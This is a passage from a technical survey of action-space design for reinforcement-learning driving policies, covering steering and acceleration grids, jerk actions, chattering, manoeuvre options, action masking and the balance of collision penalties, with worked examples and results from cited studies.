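In the crossing example, the ego vehicle chose between three accelerations and never had to steer. On a real road, steering and acceleration both vary continuously, so the designer has to pick a finite set of values, called a control grid, for the policy to choose from. If the grid doesn't include hard braking, no reward or amount of training can make the policy brake hard.

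### Why designers use a grid

Deep Q-networks need a short list of actions because their training target takes a maximum over them. PPO also works with continuous actions, but a discrete set lets its policy give high probability to several separate actions. If an obstacle blocks the lane and the car can pass it by steering 5° to either side, a softmax over steering angles can give each side a probability of about 50% and straight ahead almost none. The usual continuous policy draws its steering angle from a normal distribution. If that distribution is centred between the two good angles and has a standard deviation of 5°, 31% of the draws fall within 2° of straight ahead. The distribution can shift to one side, but the policy then rarely tries the other.

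A grid also has a drawback: the softmax scores each angle separately and ignores their order, so finding that 5° works well does not directly raise the score for 4°. In *Discretizing Continuous Action Space with Unimodal Probability Distributions for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) address this by forcing the probabilities into a single peak, so that neighbouring values rise and fall together. Their policies learned faster and performed better on difficult control tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid. However, a policy with a single peak cannot favour left and right at the same time.

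### One joint choice or two separate ones

A joint list contains every combination of control values, so its size is the product of the number of values for each control. Seven accelerations and 13 steering angles make 91 combinations, and adding three indicator settings would make 273. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) avoids this growth by giving each control its own softmax and drawing the values independently. The network then needs 7 + 13 = 20 scores instead of 91. For a robot with six joints and 11 values per joint, the number of scores falls from about 1.8 million to 66.

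A policy that samples steering and acceleration independently from two separate outputs cannot represent "brake or swerve, but not both". If the friction coefficient is 0.7, the tyres can supply about 6.9 m/s² in total. The car can brake at 6 m/s² or swerve at 5 m/s², but doing both requires $\sqrt{6^2+5^2}$ = 7.8 m/s², so the car slides. A joint policy can give each manoeuvre a probability of 50%. With separate outputs and the same probabilities, the car brakes and swerves together in 25% of cases and does neither in another 25%.

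A policy with separate outputs can still learn to always brake and never swerve, so the final policy may be just as good. The restriction matters more during training. If the car brakes with probability $p$ and swerves with probability $q$, it does exactly one of the two with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

At $q = 0.5$ this equals 0.5 for every $p$. If the car can avoid a crash only by braking or swerving, but not both, the braking output gets no useful signal until the probability of swerving moves away from 0.5.

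*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) describes an intermediate method called autoregressive choice. The policy draws an acceleration, then uses it as an input when it draws the steering angle. This can represent any joint probability distribution over the two with two short outputs, but the policy must compute them one after the other.

Cornelisse and colleagues use a joint list of steering and acceleration combinations because the two controls depend on each other. Sharp turns, for example, are less likely at high acceleration. *SAINT* (2025) found that when controls had to be coordinated, autoregressive policies and policies with separate outputs levelled off at much lower rewards. Its largest task had nearly 17 million combinations, too many for a joint list, but a driving policy with 91 combinations can use one.

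A joint list needs only a numbering scheme. PufferDrive, the simulator that Sisask and colleagues adapted, divides the action number by 13, according to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide*. The quotient selects the acceleration and the remainder selects the steering angle. Action 45, for example, gives a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 6. Both lists are numbered from zero, so these select the middle values, and the car holds its speed and drives straight.

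### How finely to divide the steering

The kinematic bicycle model, which treats each axle as a single wheel and ignores tyre slip, gives the path for each steering angle. For a steering angle $\delta$ and a wheelbase $L$, the distance between the axles, the curvature $\kappa$ and the sideways acceleration at speed $v$ are

$$\kappa = \frac{\tan\delta}{L}, \qquad a_{\text{lat}} = v^2\kappa.$$

With a wheelbase of 2.8 m, a steering angle of 2° gives a turning radius of about 80 m. A bend with a radius of 300 m needs only 0.53°. If the action set has no angle between 0° and 2°, the car has to alternate between the two to follow the bend, steering at 2° about 27% of the time. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), steering at 2° produces a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s², while the bend requires only 1.3 m/s².

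In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, policies struggled to stay aligned with the road because PufferDrive's default grid contained only sharp steering angles. The grid has 13 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. If these are radians, the smallest nonzero steering angle is 9.5°, which changes the car's heading by 3.4° in one 0.1 s step at 10 m/s. A car pointing 1° to the left that steered right to correct itself would end up pointing 2.4° to the right. At 50 km/h, the same steering angle would need more grip than a dry road offers.

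They replaced some of the sharpest steering angles with smaller ones, keeping the total at 13: 0, ±2, ±5, ±10, ±19, ±29 and ±38 degrees. With these angles, the smallest heading correction at 10 m/s is 0.7° per step. The table shows the effect of each angle for a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a friction coefficient of 1.

| Steering angle | Turning radius | Speed at 3 m/s² sideways | Speed at the limit of grip |
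|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 80 m | 56 km/h | 101 km/h |
| 5° | 32 m | 35 km/h | 64 km/h |
| 10° | 16 m | 25 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 19° | 8.1 m | 18 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 29° | 5.1 m | 14 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 38° | 3.6 m | 12 km/h | 21 km/h |

This uneven grid suits city streets, where a car needs large angles at walking pace and small ones at 50 km/h. Above 64 km/h, only −2°, 0° and 2° are usable, so a motorway policy would need a different grid. A longer vehicle turns less sharply at the same angle. PufferDrive sets the wheelbase to 60% of the vehicle's length, so a 7 m van steering at 2° has a turning radius of 120 m.

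### How hard the car can brake

The largest braking value in the grid determines which collisions the car can avoid by braking. From 50 km/h, the stopping distance $v^2/(2b)$ is 24 m at 4 m/s² and 12 m at 8 m/s². If a pedestrian steps out 18 m ahead and the car brakes at once, it stops 6 m short of them at 8 m/s², but at 4 m/s² it is still moving at 25 km/h when it reaches them.

Sisask and colleagues use PufferDrive's default accelerations of 0, ±1.33, ±2.67 and ±4 m/s². Three of these seven values are for speeding up, although a car can brake much harder than it can accelerate. A list such as −8, −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 m/s² has the same length but includes emergency braking and gentler adjustments. Braking at 8 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.82 between the tyres and the road.

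### Scaling the grid with speed

No fixed set of steering angles works equally well at 20 and 100 km/h. One alternative is to choose from a list of sideways accelerations and calculate the angle:

$$\delta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L\,a_{\text{lat}}}{v^2}\right).$$

With 13 lateral acceleration values from −3 to 3 m/s², the largest steering angle is 18.6° at 5 m/s and 1.2° at 20 m/s. The smallest non-zero angle also shrinks, from 3.2° to 0.2°, so all 13 choices stay useful. The formula fails near standstill because $v^2$ approaches zero, so the program also needs fixed limits on the steering angle and its rate of change.

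A cruder method keeps the fixed grid and clips any value that exceeds the limit. At 20 m/s, a limit of 3 m/s² turns every angle used by Sisask and colleagues except 0° into either −1.2° or 1.2°, which reduces thirteen choices to three. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) call this grid collapse in *Comfort by Construction*.

The program rebuilds the grid at every step. It first calculates which accelerations and steering rates keep the car within set comfort limits for acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The two controls affect each other because sideways acceleration depends on speed, so the program tests 17 steering rates, finds the permitted range of accelerations for each, and keeps the largest rectangle that contains only allowed combinations. It then spreads the 7 × 13 choices over this rectangle.

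The middle choice repeats the previous action if it is still permitted. If the permitted accelerations run from −1 to 2 m/s² and the last one was 0.2, the seven choices are −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 2. The same action number can therefore select different values at different times, so the policy has to observe the previous action and the edges of the rectangle.

### Choosing changes in acceleration

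Gigaflow's policy chooses jerk. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give it four values along the road, −15, −4, 0 and 4 m/s³, and three sideways, −4, 0 and 4 m/s³, which makes 12 combinations. Each decision lasts 0.3 s in training. The simulator turns it into motion as follows:

1. It adds jerk × 0.3 s to the current acceleration in each direction, with a random factor for how strongly the vehicle responds.
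2. If an acceleration changes sign, it sets that acceleration to exactly zero.
3. It limits braking to 5 m/s², forward acceleration to about 2.5 m/s² and sideways acceleration to 4 m/s².
4. It updates the speed using the average of the old and new accelerations.
5. It converts the sideways acceleration into a steering angle, limits how far and how fast the wheels can turn, and moves the car.

For example, a car starts at 10 m/s with zero acceleration, and the policy chooses jerks of −4, 0 and then 4 m/s³. With a response factor of 1, the acceleration goes to −1.2 m/s², stays there, and returns to zero. The speed falls to 9.82, 9.46 and then 9.28 m/s. Choosing zero jerk in the second step kept the car braking, whereas choosing zero from a grid of accelerations would have held its speed.

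The second step sets the acceleration to zero when its sign would change. Without this step, the coarse list could keep a car from returning to a constant speed. If the acceleration starts at zero, one choice of −15 changes it to −4.5 m/s², and each choice of 4 then adds 1.2 m/s². After four choices of 4, the acceleration would be 0.3 m/s² instead of zero. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that this step made it easier for vehicles to wait in place or hold a constant speed.

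The value of −15 is for emergencies. From 50 km/h, a car that uses it needs about 22 m to stop. If −4 were the strongest choice, braking would build up over five decisions and the car would need about 28 m.

Defining actions by sideways jerk also adapts the steering angle to speed without an extra rule. A jerk of 4 m/s³ produces a sideways acceleration of 1.2 m/s², which corresponds to a steering angle of 1.9° at 10 m/s and 0.5° at 20 m/s. At 20 m/s, the turn has a radius of 333 m, close to the 300 m bend that the 2° grid could follow only by switching between angles.

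With jerk actions, the state should include the current acceleration, because the result of each action depends on it. If two cars are moving at 10 m/s, one holding its speed and the other braking at 5 m/s², then after 0.3 s of zero jerk the first is still at 10 m/s and the second is at 8.5 m/s. Gigaflow therefore includes the steering angle and both accelerations in the observation, and PufferDrive adds the same three inputs when it is set to use jerk actions.

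### Six action spaces compared

Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained policies in PufferDrive that differed only in their action space and its limits. All training used PPO with the same settings for 2 billion steps, and each result is an average over three training runs. They tested the policies on 10,000 unseen scenes from the Waymo dataset.

| Action space | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
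|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and steering rate, no comfort limits | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Acceleration and steering angle, no comfort limits | 98.79% | 0.49% | 0.27% |
| Jerk, default grid | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Jerk, grid within comfort limits | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Acceleration and steering rate, clipped to limits | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Acceleration and steering rate, grid rebuilt at each step | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |

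The default jerk grid led to more than twice as many collisions as the acceleration grids without limits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues explain that a jerk changes the acceleration, then the speed, then the position, so it is harder to learn which choice caused a crash. The default jerk grid also has 12 combinations instead of 91 and limits the accelerations, so the gap may have several causes. Gigaflow's low crash rate shows that jerk actions can work well with enough training.

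Rebuilding the grid instead of clipping it reduced the share of vehicles leaving the road only slightly, from 0.80% to 0.71%, and the difference in collisions was within the variation between training runs. Under stricter comfort limits, the collision rate was higher with the rebuilt grid (2.27%) than with the clipped one (2.12%).

The comfort limits themselves had a much larger effect, more than tripling the collision rate. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that the policies without limits avoided collisions through abrupt manoeuvres that no passenger would accept, so their low collision rates are misleading. That is a fair objection to violent swerving in ordinary traffic, but in an emergency a real car should brake harder than is comfortable, and a strict limit rules this out. A designer can widen the limits or exempt one emergency braking action from them.

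### Chattering

A policy chatters when it switches rapidly between actions. One cause is a grid that lacks the steering angle the car needs. On the 300 m bend at 20 m/s, a car that decides every 0.1 s and alternates between 0° and 2° sways by only about 2 cm, so a reward for lane position barely changes. But the passengers feel the sideways acceleration jump between 0 and 5 m/s². If the car decided every 0.5 s, the sway would grow to about 43 cm.

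In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained a Q-learning policy in CARLA with different sets of steering values. With five values, the car oscillated and failed to stay in its lane. The table compares three finer sets, each combined with three throttle values and one brake value. The last column gives the average angle between the car and the road.

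| Steering choice | Junctions crossed | Average angle to the road |
|---|---|---|
| 9 steering angles | 74.4% | 0.88° |
| 27 steering angles | 75.8% | 0.84° |
| 27 changes in steering angle | 64.5% | 1.64° |

Going from 9 to 27 angles hardly helped, possibly because averaging already gave the car finer steering. In every test, the car used the average action of three networks saved at different points in the same training run, and averaging three choices from 9 evenly spaced angles gives 25 possible results. Toromanoff and colleagues found that this averaging reduced oscillation considerably and added less than 10% to the computing time. But the networks may disagree about which way to go round an obstacle. If two choose 10° left and one chooses 10° right, the car steers 3.3° left and may hit it.

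Chattering can also happen because nothing limits the change from one command to the next. With a grid from −4 to 4 m/s², the policy can go from full braking to full acceleration in 0.1 s, a jerk of 80 m/s³. In tests by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, unconstrained policies exceeded even the comfort limits for aggressive driving in more than a quarter of steps, mostly because of sideways jerk.

A policy with continuous actions may still choose mostly extreme values. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) found that policies sampling each control from a Gaussian distribution often drifted towards the two ends of the range. Penalising large actions reduced this tendency.

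A common remedy is to let the policy choose changes in steering. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses continuous jerk and steering rate to keep acceleration and steering smooth. But Toromanoff and colleagues found that their policy oscillated almost twice as much when it chose changes in steering. Both findings can be right because a smooth steering signal doesn't guarantee a straight path. If the wheels are at 5° and can only return gradually, the car keeps turning after it should have straightened out, then has to correct in the other direction.

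*FastRLAP* (2023) instead keeps each command close to the previous one. If the network's output is $x$, the previous action is $a_{\text{prev}}$ and the largest allowed change is $d$, the command is

$$a_{\text{prev}} + d\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{x-a_{\text{prev}}}{d}\right).$$

If the previous steering angle is 3° and each change is limited to 2°, an output of 4° becomes 3.9° and an output of 10° becomes 5.0°. Small corrections pass through almost unchanged, but a large one takes several decisions, and in an emergency that delay may matter more than smoothness.

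In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) tested a discrete version of this idea. They trained PPO policies on one CARLA map with nine lists of steering values, where −1 is fully left and 1 is fully right. Lists that covered the whole range and lists with only three values did worse in training. They then tested the five most promising lists on 11 routes, with five drives per route.

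| Steering choices | Training steps to reach a set reward | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| Change by up to 0.2, within ±0.5 | 1.02 million | 78% |
| Five fixed values from −0.2 to 0.2 | 1.41 million | 64% |
| Change by up to 0.2, within ±1 | 1.66 million | 36% |
| 11 fixed values from −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.88 million | 64% |
| The same 11 values, at most 0.2 from the last one | 2.75 million | 64% |

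The first and last lists allow almost the same movements, but an action number in the first means a change in steering, such as "turn 0.1 further left", while in the last it always means the same angle. The policy that chose changes in steering learned more than twice as fast, although Delavari and colleagues had expected the changing meaning of an action number to confuse the learner. The differences in success are less certain, with only 55 test drives per policy. None of these lists included a brake, and the throttle was either 0 or 0.2, so the results apply to following a road and not to avoiding other vehicles.

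### What random choices explore

At the start of training, a softmax policy chooses every action about equally often, so the set of available actions determines where the untrained car goes. With the steering angles of Sisask and colleagues and a decision every 0.1 s, a car at 10 m/s typically turns about 26° off course within one second, assuming the tyres don't slip. Using 13 sideways accelerations from −3 to 3 m/s² instead reduces this to about 3°, so the car stays on the road longer and encounters more situations it can learn from.

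An uneven grid can also bias the untrained car in one direction. Gigaflow's four jerk values along the road average −3.75 m/s³, so a car that picks among them at random soon brakes to a halt. The seven accelerations from −8 to 2 m/s² have the same problem, since they average −1.7 m/s². A designer who adds emergency braking can offset this by giving the hardest braking values a lower probability at the start of training. Training can still raise that probability once the policy encounters situations that need hard braking.

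Sustained manoeuvres are difficult to discover by chance. A car that chooses uniformly at random among seven accelerations every 0.1 s brakes fully for a whole second about once in 280 million attempts. It can learn to brake without such luck, because braking for a few of the ten steps lowers the impact speed or avoids some collisions. But if the collision penalty is the same at any speed, partial braking that doesn't prevent the crash doesn't improve the reward, and holding each action for longer becomes more useful.

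### Discrete against continuous control

A continuous policy can choose the 0.53° steering angle for the 300 m bend directly. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) criticises discrete actions because they change the speed only in fixed increments, but their size depends on the decision interval. An acceleration of 1.33 m/s² changes the speed by 0.13 m/s over a 0.1 s interval, which hardly matters, and by 2.7 m/s over a 2 s interval.

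Continuous policies usually choose steering and acceleration independently, so they too cannot represent "brake or swerve, but not both". *RN-D* (2026) notes that the bell curves they sample from normally have no correlation between controls. *DriveZero* (2026) replaces the bell curves with beta distributions, which have fixed ends, so every draw stays within the permitted range. It draws a jerk between −8 and 5 m/s³ and a steering rate of up to 0.8 rad/s in either direction. Both distributions have a single peak, so the policy cannot favour both passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right.

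In 2019, *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* argued that a discrete grid fine enough for smooth driving would be too large to handle. Grids of about 100 combinations of steering and acceleration have since worked well, in part because they space the steering angles more closely near zero, where the car needs finer control. Spacing the angles evenly, every 0.5° from −38° to 38°, would give 153 steering angles and, with seven accelerations, 1,071 combinations.

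In *CommonRoad-RL*, Wang, Krasowski and Althoff compared discrete and continuous actions on recorded motorway traffic, using policies trained with PPO. The discrete policy chose from nine combinations of jerk along and across the road, and the continuous policy chose from a range of accelerations. The discrete policy learned more slowly, but after 1.5 million steps the two earned similar rewards and collided, left the road and reached the goal at similar rates. Wang and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the small number of actions, but it could also come from controlling jerk instead of acceleration.

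*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* goes further and gives each control only its two extreme values. On most of its simulated robot tasks, these policies scored about as well as continuous ones. A policy can therefore earn a high return without fine control, but a car that only braked or accelerated fully would be very uncomfortable for its passengers. The comparison is of little use for driving unless the reward or the action space also accounts for comfort.

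A cleaner experiment would compare two policies that control the same quantity over the same range, one choosing from a grid and the other choosing continuous values. PufferDrive makes this easy because Emerge Lab scales its continuous acceleration and steering to the same limits as the default grid. That grid is too coarse for gentle bends, which would give the continuous policy an advantage there, so the test should also include an unevenly spaced grid.

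## Using manoeuvres as actions and ruling some out

On the 300 m bend, a coarse control grid made the car alternate between two steering angles. Manoeuvre actions avoid this because the policy only chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing to the left lane, and a controller calculates the steering and throttle.

The usual highway set has five actions: keep going, change lane left, change lane right, speed up and slow down. According to *Actions*, a documentation page for the popular highway simulator highway-env, each choice changes a target lane or a target speed, and two controllers drive the car towards the targets. A simple speed controller sets the acceleration in proportion to the difference between the target and current speeds. With a factor of 0.5 per second, raising the target from 25 to 26 m/s gives an initial acceleration of 0.5 m/s², which decreases as the car speeds up.

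For steering, *Driving Decision and Control for Autonomous Lane Change* (2019) plans a path into a gap in the next lane and follows it with pure pursuit, which steers along a circular arc through a point further along the path. If that point is $\ell$ metres away and $y$ metres to the side, the arc has a curvature of $2y/\ell^2$. A point 20 m away and 0.5 m to the left gives a radius of 400 m and, for a wheelbase of 2.8 m, a steering angle of 0.4°. Because pure pursuit calculates this angle, it does not have to be in a list of discrete steering actions.

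Manoeuvres also shorten the sequence of decisions. The default settings in highway-env's *Getting Started* give one decision per second over a 40 s drive, or 40 in total, compared with 400 at 0.1 s intervals. An untrained policy that chooses evenly among the five actions selects a lane change 40% of the time, whereas random steering angles would rarely produce one.

The drawback of using manoeuvres as actions is that the car can only do what the controller allows. If the car accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² for the first half of a lane change and decelerates at the same rate for the second half, it takes 3.7 s to move 3.5 m sideways. At 90 km/h, it travels 94 m in that time. An emergency swerve at 5 m/s² would need only 42 m, but none of the five actions is an emergency swerve.

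Braking can be just as limited. In *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making*, Pang, Wang and Li (2024) use a "decelerate" action that lowers the target speed by 1 m/s. A policy that can choose this action once per second brakes at about 1 m/s² on average, so it needs more than 300 m to stop from 90 km/h. Baheri and colleagues solve this problem by including both "brake" and "hard brake" among their eight actions, without giving the policy direct control of the pedals.

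### Manoeuvres of different lengths

A lane change may take 4 s and a speed adjustment 1 s. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, treat such actions as options, which are policies that run for a period of time and keep responding to the situation. If an option lasts $k$ steps, the Q-learning target adds up the discounted rewards along the way and discounts the next value $k$ times:

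$$y = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Suppose a cruising car receives a reward of 0.5 per step at $\gamma = 0.95$, so its value is 10. A four-step manoeuvre that changes nothing earns 1.85 in discounted reward, and the value afterwards is discounted to 0.95⁴ × 10 = 8.15, so the total is still 10. If the program discounts the next value only once, it estimates the total as 11.35. As this inflated estimate enters later targets, the value climbs towards 37, and the policy would learn to prefer manoeuvres merely because they are long.

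A lane change that was safe at the start can become dangerous halfway through. The interruption rule is to compare the options again at every step and abandon the current option $o$ when

$$Q(s,o) < \max_{o'} Q(s,o').$$

For example, if a fast car appears in the new lane, and finishing the lane change is now worth −2 while going back is worth 0.6, the ego vehicle should go back. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting a manoeuvre in this way never lowers the expected return if the values are correct. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extended the idea to tasks scored by average reward per step.

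Learned values contain errors, so a car with two nearly equal options could weave between lanes. Requiring an alternative to beat the current manoeuvre by a set margin prevents this but delays some justified interruptions. The policy also has to observe which manoeuvre is under way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the target lane and a flag for being close to the lane marking in the policy's observations.

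Action repeat can make a car overshoot a lane change, because once the car crosses the marking, a repeated "change right" refers to the next lane over. The car then has to correct. In *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) instead gave the command once and followed it with empty commands while the planner completed the manoeuvre. The success rate was 83%, compared with 84% for repetition, but the average sideways speed fell by a fifth. With a new decision at every step, the success rate was only 29.5%.

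In a later test, Liu and colleagues held lane-keeping actions for less time than lane-change actions after training, so that the car could respond sooner. When the policy chose between two hold lengths during training, the success rate was only 27.5%.

### Timed actions at junctions

Isele and colleagues had already used actions with selectable durations in 2017. Their speed-control network had 12 outputs, one for each combination of accelerating, braking or holding speed with a duration of 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps of 0.2 s. Their wait-or-go network had five outputs, four for different lengths of waiting and one for "go", which committed the car to crossing.

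They compared both with a rule that let the car go only when the time to collision exceeded a threshold. For each junction, they chose the lowest threshold that produced no collisions in 10,000 trials. The table gives the collision rates of the learned policies and the average time of a successful crossing.

| Task | Collisions, speed control | Collisions, wait or go | Time, rule | Time, speed control | Time, wait or go |
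|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 0.47% | 0.04% | 6.5 s | 5.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Left turn | 0% | 0.01% | 7.0 s | 5.3 s | 5.2 s |
| Left turn across two lanes | 0.11% | 0.01% | 7.6 s | 7.1 s | 5.4 s |
| Straight on | 0.14% | 0.01% | 6.2 s | 4.4 s | 4.6 s |
| Six-lane road, heavy traffic | 1.37% | 0.84% | 12.6 s | 9.9 s | 7.9 s |

On the six-lane road, the rule waited for every lane to clear, so it usually reached the 20 s limit and got the car across in only 39.2% of trials, compared with 29.9% for a random policy. The learned policies could start while a distant lane was still occupied, because they predicted that it would be clear by the time the car reached it.

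Most of the difference between the two learned policies on that road also came from trials that ran out of time. The speed-control policy timed out in 15.7% of trials and the wait-or-go policy in 0.7%, while their collision rates differed by only half a percentage point. Isele and colleagues concluded that choosing when to leave was enough if the view was clear. However, the other cars in these trials could brake for the ego vehicle, which made crossing less risky than it would be among inattentive drivers.

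### How a mask enters the learning algorithm

Some choices are wrong for reasons a designer can state in advance, such as changing left from the leftmost lane. Action masking removes them before the policy picks. In Q-learning, the program takes the maximum over the set of permitted actions $A(s)$, both when it chooses an action and when it computes the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s',a').$$

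It is easy to leave the mask out of the target by mistake. If the estimates in the next state are 2 for keeping the lane and 6 for a forbidden lane change, an unmasked target would keep using the 6 to update the estimates for earlier states. The car never tries the forbidden lane change, so no experience corrects the 6.

To mask forbidden actions in a softmax policy, the program replaces each one's score with a very large negative number. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four equally likely actions. Masking one raises the probability of each of the others from 0.25 to 0.33, and the update does not change the masked action's score. They prove that the result is still a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. The program must apply the same mask during the update as when the car acted. In the largest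 version of their test game, applying the mask only when acting more than doubled the training time needed to solve the task.

highway-env offers a list of available actions for this purpose. If a policy picks an unavailable one anyway, the simulator treats it as "keep going".

### Safety checks on highways

*Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) combines three masks. One keeps acceleration and jerk within the vehicle's limits, one enforces the speed limit, and one preserves a safe distance to the car in front. *Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method* (2020) checks the highest-valued action against road layout and traffic rules, and takes the next best if that action fails.

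The difficult part is deciding what counts as safe. Baheri and colleagues require

$$d - T_{\min}\,\Delta v > d_{\min},$$

where $d$ is the gap and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. With $T_{\min}$ = 2 s and $d_{\min}$ = 5 m, a gap of 20 m closing at 10 m/s fails. But a gap of 6 m between two cars at 108 km/h passes, because their speeds are equal, and the car behind would have no time to react if the one ahead braked.

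Yan and colleagues use a stricter safe distance that assumes the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. If both cars can brake at the same rate $b$ and the follower reacts after $\delta$ seconds, the required gap is about

$$v\,\delta + \frac{v^2 - v_{\text{front}}^2}{2b}.$$

For the two cars at 108 km/h, a reaction time of 0.5 s gives a distance of 15 m. Yan and colleagues apply such checks to the cars ahead and behind in the current lane and in the next one. The four yes-or-no results select a row in a table of permitted actions. The table rules out speeding up and holding speed if the car ahead is too close, and slowing down if the car behind is too close. Changing lane requires safe gaps to the cars ahead and behind in the new lane.

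### Two experiments with masks

Liu and colleagues tested masks on two-way roads with traffic lights, 32 other vehicles and 20 routes. They trained each configuration ten times without a mask, added the masks after training and ran 100 test drives per trained policy. Without a mask, the median success rate was 83%. Forbidding lane changes while the car moved slowly in its navigation lane raised it to 84.5%, a gain too small to mean much. Also forbidding the opposite and cycle lanes raised it to 90%. This second rule slowed the car slightly, because overtaking sometimes requires the opposite lane.

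Yan and colleagues trained and tested their policies in CARLA. The table shows the share of two-lane test drives without a collision, first in normal traffic and then in traffic where other cars sometimes forced their way into the ego vehicle's lane.

| Method | Normal traffic | Forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network with a collision penalty | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Penalty weight adjusted during training | 96.9% | 37.9% |
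| Safe-distance check on each action | 100% | 38.0% |
| Same check with improved lane assignment | 100% | 87.5% |
| Full method | 100% | 92.9% |

The first row makes masks look better than they are. A policy that crashes in more than nine out of ten drives in normal traffic has hardly learned the task, and adjusting the penalty weight alone brought its performance close to that of the masked policies in those conditions.

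The jump from 38.0% to 87.5% is more informative. The improved check counts a car near the lane marking as being in both lanes, so it detects an intruding car earlier. Other changes came with the improved check, including a single "change lane" action in place of left and right, but the result suggests that the quality of the check matters more than having one. The full method adds separate networks for reduced action lists and a reward that depends on the safe distances.

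In these "highway" drives, the ego vehicle was limited to 36 km/h and the others started at about 20 km/h. With braking at 6 m/s², the formula above requires a gap of about 11 m at those speeds, but 62 m for a car at 130 km/h behind one at 100 km/h. In dense motorway traffic, the same mask could therefore forbid nearly every lane change.

### How masks fail

A mask may rule out every action. If it sets all five scores to the same large negative number, the softmax gives each forbidden action a probability of 20%, and the car picks one at random. The designer therefore has to specify a fallback. Delavari and colleagues describe a lane-change mask that switches to adaptive cruise control when no safe action remains. Yan and colleagues fall back on holding speed when the cars ahead and behind are both too close and the next lane is blocked. Holding speed is a doubtful choice if the car ahead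 is stopping, because braking would at least make the impact less severe. Baheri and colleagues choose between holding speed, braking and hard braking according to the time to collision.

The policy may also come to depend on the mask. It gets no experience of actions it never takes, so it can't learn why they are bad. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained policies with masks on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The best scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. Training the network to predict which actions were valid largely solved this, with a score of 43.2 using the predicted masks.

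Baheri and colleagues store each rejected action with a large penalty, and the car carries out a safe replacement instead. Half of every training batch comes from these stored rejections. The program must record the penalty with the rejected action and the resulting outcome with the replacement. Otherwise a policy could learn that a dangerous lane change is harmless, because the car kept its lane whenever the policy chose one.

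Finally, a mask depends on accurate predictions. *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rejects a lane change if the predicted paths come too close, assuming that the other cars keep their speed and lane. This test would allow a lane change 20 m ahead of a car travelling at the same speed, but if that car then accelerates at 2 m/s² for 4 s, the gap shrinks to 4 m. Baheri and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the surrounding traffic several steps ahead and penalised actions that led to a predicted violation, which reduced collisions further. In SARAD, Wu and colleagues use a small language model to estimate the collision risk of a chosen manoeuvre, with rules such as emergency braking as a fallback. SARAD's examples of danger came only from the last three frames before a crash, when a warning may be too late.

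### Masks or penalties alone

Masks are clearly better than penalties for handling impossible actions. In the strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used, masked policies solved the task on all four map sizes, while policies trained only with penalties for invalid actions earned almost no reward on the three larger maps. Most actions in that game are invalid, so a five-action driving policy has less to gain from masking. But Zabounidis and colleagues found that training without masks can suppress useful actions that are rarely valid. When a policy learns to avoid an action in the many situations where it is invalid, it also becomes less likely to choose that action in the few where it is needed. This could happen with a change into an exit lane, which is impossible along most of a motorway.

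Unsafe actions are harder to identify, because masking them requires predicting what other drivers will do. A penalty needs no such prediction, since the policy learns from what happens, but the policy can still choose actions with a small risk of a crash if they bring enough other reward. A mask can rule out those actions where the danger is predictable, though a cautious mask may leave the car waiting, as the time-to-collision rule did on the six-lane road.

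It is sensible to always mask impossible actions, mask unsafe ones only where the check is reliable, and keep the collision penalty for everything else. Even with Yan and colleagues' full method, the car crashed in 7.1% of the drives with forced lane changes, and a policy can learn from such crashes only if the reward function penalises them.

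## Setting the collision penalty

Multiplying every reward in a task by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, so the effect of a collision penalty depends on its size relative to how much reward the vehicle gains by driving and how much it loses by waiting. Knox and colleagues examined this balance by reviewing 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studying ten of them in detail. The vehicle could crash in nine of those ten tasks.

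### Comparing a crash with staying parked

Knox and colleagues compare a vehicle that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked until time runs out. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked vehicle, so staying parked should have the higher return. In seven of the nine tasks, however, the vehicle that crashed had the higher return.

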